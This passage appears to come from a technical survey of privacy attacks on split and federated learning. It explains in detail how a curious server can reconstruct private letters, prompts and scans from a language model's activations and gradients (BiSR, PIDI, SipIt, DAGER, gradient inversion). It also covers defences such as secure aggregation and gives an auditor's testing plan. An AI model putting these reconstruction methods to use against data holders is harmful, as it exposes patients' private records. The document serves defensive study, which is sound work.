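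Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss*, made use of the attacker's shortage of labels. Ordinary training packs records of the same class tightly together, so a few examples represent them all. Their method pushes those records apart, as if they were electric charges of the same sign, by adding a penalty to the loss:

L + α · Σ 1/angle(z, z′)

The sum covers every pair of activations with the same label, and α sets the strength of the push. The records spread out towards the boundaries between classes, where a small error in placing a boundary misclassifies many of them. The hospital can still place the boundaries well because it has all the labels, but an attacker with a few examples can't. The hospital could calculate the penalty itself, since it receives z and has the labels.

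They tested the method on three image datasets and one text dataset. At the same model accuracy, attackers did worse against this method than against random label flipping or an older penalty that reduces the statistical link between activations and labels. Under many settings, an attacker with a few labels did no better than one training from scratch, although stronger settings usually lowered the model's accuracy too. Clustering the activations worked less well than clustering the raw records.

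However, an attacker who could read earlier layers did somewhat better, and the hospital's server can read every layer of the body. The method also protects only the activations after training. Zheng and colleagues suggest training on non-sensitive data or using cryptography to stop the gradients from leaking labels during training.

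## Language models with both ends on the data holder's machine

Attacks on the hospital's chest-scan classifier had to start by imitating a head that nobody outside the hospital had seen. But the letter-writing assistant starts from public weights, so the company begins with an exact copy of the head and tail. Fine-tuning usually changes those weights only a little, so that copy may stay close throughout. The assistant's private labels are also the text of the letter, shifted by one token, so the company can use the gradients to recover the letter.

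### When the label is the next word

With a one-layer tail, the gradient at the cut is Wᵀ(p − y), where W holds the final layer's weights, p the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer. A server that doesn't know W can only group similar gradients together. The company does know W at the start of training, and it sent the hospital z, so it can work out p as well. If g is the gradient that comes back for one position in the letter, then, apart from a scaling factor,

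Wᵀp − g = Wᵀy = w_c

where w_c is the row of W that belongs to the correct next token. The company does one subtraction and looks up the row.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, whose rows in W are (1, 0) for "fever", (0, 1) for "cough" and (1, 1) for "rash". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then Wᵀp is (0.7, 0.5). If the hospital sends back the gradient (0.7, −0.5), subtracting it from Wᵀp gives (0, 1), which is the row for "cough", so the next word in the letter is "cough".

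The hospital's tail also includes blocks 31 and 32, and its weights drift during training, so the company can't recover the next tokens by subtraction alone. It has to guess them, run the guess through the public tail and check whether the resulting gradient matches the one the hospital sent. Which words are labels also depends on what the hospital trains the assistant to write. If the hospital computed the loss only on the last paragraph of each letter, only the words in that paragraph would be labels, but the activations sent to the company would still cover every word the head reads.

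### Four megabytes for two kilobytes of text

If each token's activation consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, a 500-token letter of about 2 kilobytes becomes about 4 megabytes of activations each time it crosses a cut. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, while the activation for that token contains 65,536 bits.

An attacker doesn't need most of those bits. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) compressed each activation after the sixth block of Llama 2 from 4,096 numbers per token to 128. The text they recovered from these scored over 60% on a measure of overlap with the original. With 32 numbers per token, the score was still 40%.

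### BiSR: a guess and two corrections

BiSR, an attack by Qin and colleagues, targets a language model whose first and last layers (the head and tail) are on the data holder's machine. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol while trying to recover the data, so checks on the gradients can't detect it. The server has some auxiliary text and the public starting weights of the head and tail, but never their current weights.

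1. Train a decoder. The server runs the auxiliary text through a frozen copy of the public head and trains a small network to turn the activations back into tokens. It then applies this decoder to the hospital's activations, h, to get a first guess at the letter.
2. Correct the guess with the gradients. The server passes the real z through the public tail and computes the gradient g′ that its guess would have produced. It adjusts the guess to bring g′ closer to the hospital's gradient g.
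3. Correct the guess with the activations. The server looks up the embedding of each guessed token, which is the list of numbers that the model's table assigns to it. It adjusts these embeddings until the public head turns them into something close to h, then picks the real token nearest to each one.

For the gradients, the server minimises

β‖g′ − g‖₂ + (1 − β)‖g′ − g‖₁

which mixes the ordinary distance between the two gradients with the sum of their absolute differences. Qin and colleagues set β to 0.85. For the activations, they compared directions instead of distances, which worked much better.

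Both corrections can apply to the same guess because the labels are the inputs shifted by one place. The label at position 7 is the input at position 8, so whatever the server learns about that label also applies to that input.

In the main experiments on Llama 2, the data holder kept the first six of the model's 32 blocks (the head) and the last five (the tail), and trained only the small tables that LoRA adds. The scores below use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the recovered text and the original, with 100 for a perfect copy.

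| Private text | Decoder without public weights | Decoder with public weights | After gradients only | After activations only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and similar details in news stories | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 47.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths problems | 42.3 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Everyday how-to questions | 32.6 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
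| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 |

An attacker who knew the head's design but not its starting weights scored 33 to 60. Knowing the starting weights added only five points on programming tasks but 43 to 50 points on all other tasks. The full attack scored 92.6 to 99.8 on GPT2-large, an older and smaller model, and 86.5 to 100 on ChatGLM3-6B.

Each run covered only a few dozen texts, none longer than 512 tokens, and the joint training lasted at most 600 steps. The researchers trained on batches of two texts. Larger batches made both corrections less effective, but the decoder worked just as well because it processes each text's activations separately.

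### What the decoder needs to have read

The auxiliary text in those experiments was unusually helpful for the news stories. It came from the same news collection, with GPT-4 having swapped the names, dates and other details for different ones. Qin and colleagues also trained decoders on other material and tested them on the details in the news stories, without the two corrections:

| Text used to train the decoder | Score on names, dates and similar details |
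|---|---|
| News from the same collection | 97.5 |
| The same news with the details swapped | 95.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 75.4 |
| The same news with the details replaced by tags such as "person" | 74.2 |
| School maths problems | 52.6 |
| Everyday how-to questions | 42.6 |
| Programming tasks | 39.1 |

They write that the decoder's scores stayed above 50 in all such tests, but the bottom two rows don't.

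The pattern suggests that the decoder mostly learns what each token looks like after it has passed through the head. It can recover a name it has never seen in that story as long as it has seen many names. Inspecting the decoder supports this, since it relied on the activations of the current token and the few before it. Even the simplest possible decoder, a single table of weights, scored 77 on the how-to questions, compared with 84 for the standard one.

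A company that wanted to read this hospital's discharge letters would therefore need text containing drug names, diagnoses and surnames, but it wouldn't need letters from the hospital itself. Such text is easy to find. The corrections make up for much of what the auxiliary text lacks, and on programming tasks they raised the score from 65 to 93.

### Prompts and drafts after training

BiSR recovers letters from the training set. Once the assistant is in use, the company no longer receives gradients, but it still handles the activations for every prompt and draft.

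*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) introduces an attack called PIDI for this stage. The model writes a draft one token at a time, and the hospital feeds each new token back through the head to get the next one. The company therefore receives head activations for the prompt and for every draft token except the last. PIDI uses these activations together with what the company sends back to the tail.

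The server makes a first guess at the prompt with a decoder like BiSR's. It makes a first guess at the draft by running the body's output through the public tail and taking the most likely tokens. This guess contains errors because fine-tuning has changed the real tail and because the model sometimes picks at random among the likely tokens.

The server then corrects both guesses by adjusting the embeddings until the public head reproduces the activations the server received. Long texts make this search unreliable, so PIDI divides the text into patches of 50 tokens and solves them in order. This works because a language model processes text from left to right, so the activations for the first 50 tokens don't depend on later tokens. A final search adjusts all the patches together.

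Gu and colleagues tested three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with four blocks in the head and four in the tail. They scored 200 conversations from each dataset with BLEU, which rewards short runs of words that match the original and gives 1 for a perfect copy. Averaged over prompts and responses, the nine combinations of model and dataset scored from 0.801 to 0.985. The table gives the range across the three models:

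| Texts | Prompts | Responses | Responses from the public tail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company filings | 0.844–0.877 | 0.891–0.907 | 0.800–0.863 |
| Questions from patients | 0.931–0.951 | 0.658–0.851 | 0.471–0.522 |
| General instructions | 0.857–0.996 | 0.895–0.975 | 0.646–0.807 |

The attack in the last column matters because it takes almost no work. The server runs its own output through a tail it downloaded, without auxiliary data or a search. On the company filings, this recovered most of each answer.

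On patient questions with Qwen, PIDI scored 0.658 on the responses, while a simpler search that started from the public tail's guess scored 0.847. The auxiliary data was also favourable to the attack because, although there were only 50 samples, they came from the same dataset that the data holder had used for fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues varied the number of samples and found that PIDI's final score held up with few of them, but they didn't report what happens when the samples come from another source.

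### Why the activations still contain the whole text

These attacks make mistakes, but in the usual kind of language model, the words they miss are almost never lost from the activations. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that any two different texts, up to a fixed maximum length, almost surely produce different activations in such a model, even if one compares only the activation for the last token.

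Take two different texts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last token's activation when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two texts collide if D(θ) = 0. The proof that this almost never happens has four parts.

1. Smooth operations such as sums, products and exponentials make up the model, so D is what mathematicians call a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area.
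2. D isn't zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that separate the two texts.
3. A model that starts from random weights therefore has zero probability of starting at a collision.
4. Each training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The probability is still zero after any finite number of steps.

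The number of texts up to the maximum length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once. It also holds for the activations at a cut, because two texts that gave the same activations there would also give the same activations at the end of the model.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, smooth operations and plain gradient descent. Real models round their numbers, and developers usually train them with a variant of gradient descent called Adam. To test whether these differences matter in practice, the researchers used six models to compare about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 texts, and found no collisions. Rounding the weights of several models to four or eight bits didn't produce any either.

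### Reading the text back, one token at a time

The same paper introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the exact text when the attacker has the head's weights and the activation for every token. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidates from the vocabulary through the head until one produces the observed activation, which identifies the first token. The second activation depends on the first two tokens. Since the attacker now knows the first, the same search finds the second, and the attacker repeats it for each later token.

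Trying every possible 1,000-token letter from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take 32,000^1,000 checks. Recovering the letter with SipIt would take at most 32 million, and SipIt avoids nearly all of those by using gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

On GPT-2 Small, the method recovered all 100 test prompts perfectly, averaging 28 seconds each. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and ten of the prompts were random strings, which can't be guessed from context. The method also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits. It took about 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral and 549 on Llama, and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary.

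At the Mistral rate, recovering a 1,000-token letter by search would take about three hours on one processor, and recovering all 20,000 letters would take about seven years. A trained decoder decodes a letter in a single pass, so a company that wanted all the letters would probably use the decoder and search only for the ones it cared about.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied which words such searches get wrong. Their method adjusts an embedding, without requiring it to match a real token, until it reproduces the observed activation, and then looks for the nearest real tokens. On ten-token prompts with GPT-2 Small, allowing twice as many steps and considering five times as many candidates raised the share of prompts recovered without error from 66.9% to 97.5%. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, SipIt made no mistakes,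 while their method got 96% right and took about 47 times as long per token.

Most of the errors were on words like "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered almost perfectly. An average score may therefore understate how much privacy a patient loses, since a recovered letter could lack several small words and still have the right name, dose and diagnosis.

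The attacker can also tell which recoveries are correct without seeing the original, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the result with the observed activations. The accumulated error was around ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct prompts than for wrong ones. The attacks on chest scans had no such check.

All of this requires the exact weights. The company has them at the first training step unless the hospital has already altered the head. If the hospital never trains the head, perhaps to save computing, the company has the exact weights for every letter and every later prompt.

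### A deeper head

Keeping more blocks private is the most obvious way to make recovery harder. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protects the data when the attacker has the exact weights. Searching directly for the embeddings works for shallow layers, but at deeper layers the gradients that guide the search become so large that they misdirect it. They instead build each embedding as a mixture of fixed base directions taken from the model's token table, and search for the proportions.

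They tried both searches on 479 short prompts and Llama 2. The table gives the direct search after block 2 and the mixture search for the other depths. Token match is the F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented tokens:

| Blocks the text has passed through, out of 32 | Prompts recovered exactly | Token match, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
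| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Depth hinders this search, but a well-tuned version did much better on longer medical texts. It recovered one 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of Llama 3 8B with a token match of 86.9. Its mistakes were often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

SipIt's running time rose only slightly with depth, as one would expect from the theorem. When the attacker has the exact weights, a deeper head makes some search methods less reliable but removes no information about the text.

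Depth gives more protection when the attacker has only approximate weights. Gu and colleagues ran PIDI on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 blocks, and moved both cuts inwards:

| Blocks in the head and in the tail | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.844 | 0.891 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.726 | 0.842 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.623 | 0.828 |

In the last row, the data holder runs 43% of the blocks itself. That is a lot of computing when the arrangement is meant to spare the data holder that work, and by this measure more than half of the wording is still exposed. The hospital in the example keeps only two blocks at each end.

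### A changed head

Qin and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changes the head too little to make the company's copy out of date, which they call the "not-too-far" property. They tested this by fine-tuning the head and tail on programming tasks before the joint training began. After 24,000 steps, which at two texts per step would be a little more than two passes over the hospital's letters, the added LoRA tables were about 1.7 times as large as without this extra training. BiSR scored 95.1 on how-to questions with the extra training and 93.2 without it.

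BiSR scored 96.5 against Vicuna, a chatbot that other developers had made by fine-tuning Llama 2. The attack used only Llama 2's weights, not Vicuna's.

Dong and colleagues found the reverse. Their search reached a token match of about 91 on long mental-health questions when they had the exact weights of Llama 3. Their best result was 43 against a medical model fine-tuned from Llama 3, and 31 against Llama 3.1, a later release that had been trained further. They got these lower scores even after adjusting their copy to imitate the target's activations on their own texts.

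The two groups used different models, depths and methods, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. Dong and colleagues attacked the middle of the network, where small changes in 16 blocks can add up, while BiSR's results come from the sixth block. Dong and colleagues' search also has to find the right token among close neighbours, and even a small mismatch can make it choose the wrong one, whereas BiSR starts from a decoder that tolerates some mismatch. The hospital's cut, after block 2, is closer to BiSR's.

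Timing also helps the company, because it receives activations for every letter during the first pass over the data, when the head has changed least, and it can save them. SipIt still finds the right token if the error in an activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, and using a slightly outdated copy of the head introduces such an error. Nobody has measured how many training steps it takes for this error to exceed that limit. The hospital's auditor could get a rough estimate by training one decoder on the public head and comparing how well it recovers text from the first-pass and last-pass activations.

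A changed head therefore helps only if the change is large and is made before the first letter goes through the head. Defences such as DualGuard and ADMI try to do this, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes only small changes, and only after letters have started going through.

Public starting weights may help the company less against a chest-scan classifier than against the assistant. Qin and colleagues trained a decoder on a public image model and found that it performed much worse as the target model was fine-tuned further, while a similar attack on a language model hardly changed. They tested only one image model and consider the finding preliminary.

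### A secret head

The hospital could try to keep the company from having any copy of the head. Choosing a commercial model instead of a public one wouldn't achieve this, because the vendor that supplies the head knows its starting weights. The hospital would have to build its own.

Qin and colleagues argue that this leaves little freedom, since any head has to produce activations that the existing body can use. Their results with Vicuna and with the altered heads support this, but in both cases the head was derived from the one the attacker had. They didn't try a head trained from random weights to fit a public body. The scores of 33 to 60 for a decoder without public weights suggest that keeping the weights secret would help, but the real head in that test also came from the public model, and only the attacker lacked the weights.

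Even a completely secret head offers little protection if someone at the company has a user account, because they can train a decoder on their own prompts and the activations that reach the server. Dong and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, treating its weights as unknown. They recovered 61.4% of short prompts similar to the training prompts without any error, with a token match of 96.9. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the token match was 81.6.

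Their decoder failed on programming questions after training on general text, so the attacker needs to type text similar to the data they want to recover. An employee with a clinical account could use published case reports. The account would also let the attacker observe the fine-tuned head's current behavior and repeat the process whenever the hospital changed the head.

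## Sharing only the middle layers in federated learning

In the three-part split, the server handles the activations of every record. Hospitals able to run a whole network can avoid this with federated learning. In each round, the server sends out the current weights, and each hospital trains the whole network on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights. The server then averages these changes.

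*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions of federated learning. In federated SGD, the data holder computes one gradient and sends it. In federated averaging, the data holder takes several training steps and then sends only the total change to the model's weights. For example, a hospital that trains on 2,000 scans five times in batches of 50 takes 200 steps before sending its update.

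Data holders can also keep some layers out of the exchange. In FedPer, a scheme from 2019, they keep the last layers and share the rest. In LG-FedAvg, from 2020, they keep the first layers. The designers mainly wanted networks that suit clients with different kinds of data. A group of hospitals training a chest-scan classifier could keep both ends and share only the middle, which looks like the three-part split but gives the server much less:

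| | Federated, whole network shared | Federated, middle layers shared | Three-part split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the middle layers | Data holder | Data holder | Server |
| Current weights the server has | All | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| Activations the server receives | None | None | Every record's, at both cuts |
| Gradients the server receives | One update per round, for all weights | One update per round, for the middle weights | One per record, at the upper cut |

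The gradient for a linear layer's weights is the layer's input multiplied by the gradient at its output. A split-learning server has both factors for each record, while a federated server has only the sum of their products over a batch. The split-learning server can therefore also run any attack that works on one step's middle-layer gradients.

### Searching for a record that gives the same gradient

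Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that shared gradients can reveal training records. The server has the weights w and a gradient g. It starts with a random image x′ and label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both to minimise

‖∂L(x′, y′)/∂w − g‖²

This attack is gradient inversion by matching. It recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token, but Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that it was limited to small images, simple networks and batches of up to eight. BiSR's first correction applies the same idea to the gradient at a cut.

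Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction of the gradient, because its length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They minimised

1 − cos(∂L(x′, y)/∂w, g) + α · TV(x′)

where TV is the same smoothness penalty that UnSplit uses, and the server already knows the label y.

Geiping and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, converted here from decibels, show that how accurately each search recovers an image depends heavily on the network. On a shallow, untrained network, the older search's error for a typical pixel was about 0.5% of the range from black to white, and the new search's was 13%. On a trained 20-layer network, the older search was off by 45% and the new one by 20%. A plain grey square would be off by about 25%, only slightly more than the new search, so the improvement is easier to see in the images than in the numbers. They also recovered recognisable photographs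 from a trained 152-layer network, though they recovered almost nothing of a picture of a black swan.

### Recovering the input by division

For a fully connected layer, the server doesn't need to search. Neuron j computes oⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, where b is the bias, a constant that training also adjusts. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = (∂L/∂oⱼ) · xᵢ and ∂L/∂bⱼ = ∂L/∂oⱼ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives xᵢ. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient at the neuron's output is −0.4. The data holder then sends weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) and a bias gradient of −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by −0.4 recovers the input exactly.

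Geiping and colleagues proved that the input to a fully connected layer with a bias can be computed from the layer's gradients, wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as at least one of its neurons has a non-zero gradient. If the layer has no bias, the weight gradients still determine the input up to an unknown scale.

With a batch, the same division gives a mixture of the records, as the equations in *Privacy-preserving quantum federated learning via gradient hiding* (2023) show. Adding a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), with a gradient of −0.1 at the neuron changes the result to (0.28, 0.42, 0.78), which is four parts of the first record to one part of the second.

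Some neurons still expose a single record. If a ReLU neuron switches on for only one record in the batch, the others add nothing to its gradient, so its row of the gradient gives that record exactly. *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020) found that records from different classes tend to affect different rows, which can also separate them.

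### What keeping the first layers back changes

If the first layer is fully connected and the data holder shares that layer's gradient, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record. If the data holder keeps the first layers private, the same division at the first shared linear layer recovers that layer's input. For a single record, this input is the activation h that a split-learning server receives in the first message. The bias gradient of the last shared layer is likewise the gradient at that layer's output, which a split-learning server receives in the third message.

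The attacker must still work back through the private head. To do this, the attacker uses an imitation of the head for a scan classifier, or the public starting weights for a language model.

Keeping the first and last layers private does remove some easy targets. *APRIL* (2021) traces one leak in image Transformers to the position embedding, a table near the input that records each patch's position in the picture. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how a server can read a single record's label from the signs of the values in the final layer's gradient, which it can't do if it never receives that gradient.

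Text needs a different method because every token passes through the same linear layer, so one 1,000-token letter acts as a batch of 1,000. Each row of the layer's weight gradient is a linear combination of the tokens' activations. *DAGER* (2024) uses the fact that these combinations lie in a smaller subspace when the batch has fewer tokens than the activation has dimensions. The attacker computes the activation that each candidate token would produce and checks whether it lies in that subspace, which is almost never true of a wrong candidate.

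With activations of 4,096 numbers, this test could handle a batch of four 1,000-token letters but not five. Without defences, according to the paper, receiving such gradients is "essentially equivalent to receiving the client data directly".

*DAGER* uses the gradients of the first two attention layers, where checking candidates takes little compute. If the hospital withheld blocks 1 and 2, the attacker would have to run candidates through its own copy of those blocks, extending the text from left to right as SipIt does. Fine-tuning would have changed the real blocks, so the attacker would also have to allow for some error when testing candidates.

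### Attacks with some of the gradients missing

Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, recovered a language model's training text from the gradients of a single Transformer layer, and even from those of one linear component with 0.54% of the model's parameters. Adding noise during training gave only limited protection. Withholding a layer's gradient is therefore weak protection when the attacker has the whole model's weights, as in this study. But a server that receives only the middle layers lacks both the gradients and the current weights of the first and last layers.

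Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, came closer to testing private ends. Their attacker sits on the client's device, and a secure enclave hides chosen layers. On a five-layer image network, hiding the second layer was enough to leave only blurry reconstructions, while hiding the last did most to hinder membership inference. They therefore recommend hiding an early layer and the last one, and leaving the middle exposed. The other attacks did better:

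| Attack | Layers hidden | AUROC with nothing hidden | AUROC with layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, five-layer network | Last | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Membership, AlexNet | Last three of eight | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Property inference, five-layer network | Last four | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Property inference, five-layer network | Two at a time, changing between rounds | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The property inference tests looked for traits such as sex in the training photographs. An attacker who could see only one layer reached an AUROC of 0.85, so keeping the first and last layers private is unlikely to hide facts about a hospital's patients as a group. Rotating which layers were hidden gave better protection, but the attacker filled in the missing layers with simple averages, and a more careful attacker might succeed more often.

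In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) present HyperFL++, a newer scheme that goes further than withholding layers. Each client keeps its classifier private and shares only a second network, which generates the weights of the earlier layers from a list of numbers that the client also keeps secret. When the researchers ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on single CIFAR-10 images, the typical pixel error was about 38%, compared with 16% under federated averaging. HyperFL++ was also more accurate than federated averaging in most tests.

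They argue that the attack must fail because the server can't compute gradients through a classifier it doesn't have. But PCAT and SDAR got past a private tail by training a substitute for it, and the 2020 attack used in this test doesn't train one. The results show that the scheme stops that attack, but not that it would stop a server that knows about the defence.

Fine-tuning with adapters, the small added tables that LoRA trains, also shares only part of the gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recovered small images from adapter gradients but not large ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) improved an existing attack on image Transformers fine-tuned this way. The improved attack still worked better than the original under mild noise and a cap on the gradient's length, but ten times as much noise badly degraded both attacks.

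### Larger batches and several local steps

Guo, Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the matching attack's error, part of which grows with the square root of batch size times image size. Going from one record to 64 multiplies that part by eight, and going from images 32 pixels wide to 224 multiplies it by seven. But a higher upper limit doesn't guarantee that an attack will do badly. The proof also assumes that the search has no false minima, which is rarely true for neural networks.

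Larger batches protect most records, but not all. When Geiping and colleagues attacked the average gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed identifiable objects. A hospital can't tell in advance which patients' scans would be recognisable.

Studies disagree on whether more local steps make reconstruction harder. Geiping and colleagues found no loss of quality for a single image after 100 steps. For eight images, the typical pixel error was about 15% after either one pass over the data or five. But *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that reconstruction gets much harder as local steps increase, and Guo, Wang and colleagues found that taking several steps hinders the attack.

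The setups explain part of the difference. Geiping and colleagues tested an untrained network, with the client using the same images at every step. Their server also had the learning rate and the number of steps. A hospital that uses different scans at each step makes them harder for the server to recover, but it may not be able to keep the learning rate and number of steps secret from a company that supplies the training software.

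### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of several clients' updates without seeing any one of them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 2 and 4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 10. They send:

- A: 5 + 7 + 3 = 15
- B: 2 − 7 + 10 = 5
- C: 4 − 3 − 10 = −9

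The total is 11, the same as 5 + 2 + 4, but none of the three messages reveals its sender's update.

Huang and colleagues point out that the server can still run gradient inversion on the sum of the hospitals' updates. Secure aggregation therefore protects records much as a larger batch would, and it also prevents the server from telling which hospital a recovered record came from. If a hospital trains alone with one company, secure aggregation doesn't help, because the sum is just that hospital's update. It also can't hide the individual messages in the three-part split, because the server needs each record's activations separately to run the body on them.

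### How realistic the published attacks are

Much of the dispute is about what the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues found that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on knowing the private labels and the batch normalisation statistics (the averages and variances that some networks use to rescale each batch). Without the statistics, the attack recovered small images in less detail and couldn't recover recognisable large images. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, agreed that existing attacks were impractical when clients update these statistics during training, but built one that works in that case.

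Du, Hu and colleagues call gradient inversion "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that it worked only early in training, and that simple processing such as rounding the gradients stopped it with little loss of accuracy. The finding about processing holds only for the attacks they tried. In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to turn gradients back into records. For both images and text, this attack defeated compression defences that had stopped earlier ones.

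Malicious servers can get much better results. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a server that adjusts first-layer biases to control which neurons respond to which records. Sceptics reply that clients can spot such changes, and Guo, Wang and colleagues advise clients to check every model they receive. Keeping the first and last layers private also helps. Geiping and colleagues' subtlest attack, which swaps two classes in the final layer to enlarge the gradients, is impossible if the server doesn't control that layer. A server could still tamper with the first shared layer, but it would recover activations instead of records.

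Most of the sceptical results concern images. Du, Hu and colleagues also consider the threat to language models limited, but *DAGER* shows that an honest-but-curious server can recover large batches of text exactly. The later *SPEAR++* (2025) scales up this kind of exact attack for linear layers with ReLU, but acknowledges that researchers still have a poor understanding of when gradient inversion is a realistic threat. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that leakage can build up over several rounds.

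Before joining, a hospital can test how much protection it would gain by keeping the first and last layers private. Its auditor should compute the exact updates the hospital would send, using the planned batch size and number of local steps, and attack them twice. The first attack uses the real first and last layers, to find the worst case. The second uses substitutes trained from the public weights or on auxiliary data. If the second attack recovers nearly as much data as the first, keeping those layers private adds little protection.

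## Choosing where to cut and disguising what crosses the cut

A hospital that can't run the whole network has to keep sending activations to the company. It can still choose how many blocks to run itself, which layers to train, and how to alter the activations before sending them.

### Keeping more blocks

Keeping more blocks private protects text poorly on its own, as PIDI's results with six private blocks at each end showed, but it may make other defences more effective. Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VFLAIR-LLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for split language models. They combined heads of two to five blocks with four defences, each at its best setting. With larger heads, attacks tended to recover less and the model tended to be more accurate. The benefit was clearer for defences that disturb the activations than for those that train the network to hide its input.

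That test differs from the hospital's case because it used BERT, a small older language model, to classify reviews in a two-part split, and it tried two older search attacks instead of BiSR. Gu and colleagues, who built PIDI, also varied the depth of a three-part split while using their own defence, ADMI. PIDI's score stayed between 0.004 and 0.017 with three to six blocks at each end, so extra blocks made almost no difference.

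Each extra block the hospital runs requires more memory and computing. In a seven-billion-parameter model with 32 blocks, a block has about 200 million weights. Storing them takes 0.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training all of them in the usual way takes about 3 gigabytes. Each block also adds about 3% of the model's computing to the hospital's share.

Even so, modest hardware can run a few blocks. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the first five blocks and the last block of a three-billion-parameter Llama on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The layers took up 2.7 gigabytes, and the computer took 3.7 seconds to process 1,024 tokens of training text. At that rate, the computer would need about 20 hours to do its share of one pass over the hospital's 20 million tokens.

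The three-part split doubles the traffic of a two-part split in which the server has the labels, but keeping the labels private without a private tail would require even more traffic. In the two-part version that *VFLAIR-LLM* describes, the server sends its predictions to the data holder, who computes the loss and returns a gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the predictions and the gradient each contain 32,000 numbers per token instead of 4,096, so total traffic would be over four times that of the three-part split. Each gradient would also reveal the correct word to the server, because only that word's entry would be negative.

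The connection also slows the finished assistant. In the benchmark, Llama 3 8B produced 23.3 tokens per second when run in one place and 15.4 when split across a 300-megabit link. Each token added 16 kilobytes of traffic.

### Choosing which layers to train

Leaving the company's blocks at their public weights would keep the letters out of the body, and it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Jin and colleagues compared training only the two ends with training the whole network, using four models and two tasks that involved sorting customer requests by intent. Accuracy differed by less than three percentage points in all eight comparisons, though drafting letters may be more demanding than this sorting.

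If the hospital also freezes the head and trains only the tail, no gradients need to cross either cut. This halves the training traffic and rules out every attack that relies on gradients. But it leaves every letter vulnerable to SipIt, because the company's copy of the head still matches the hospital's exactly.

### Measuring leakage without running an attack

Fisher information, a tool from statistics, measures how precisely someone could estimate an input from a noisy output. Suppose the hospital adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the head's output. Let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. Then

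F = JᵀJ / σ²

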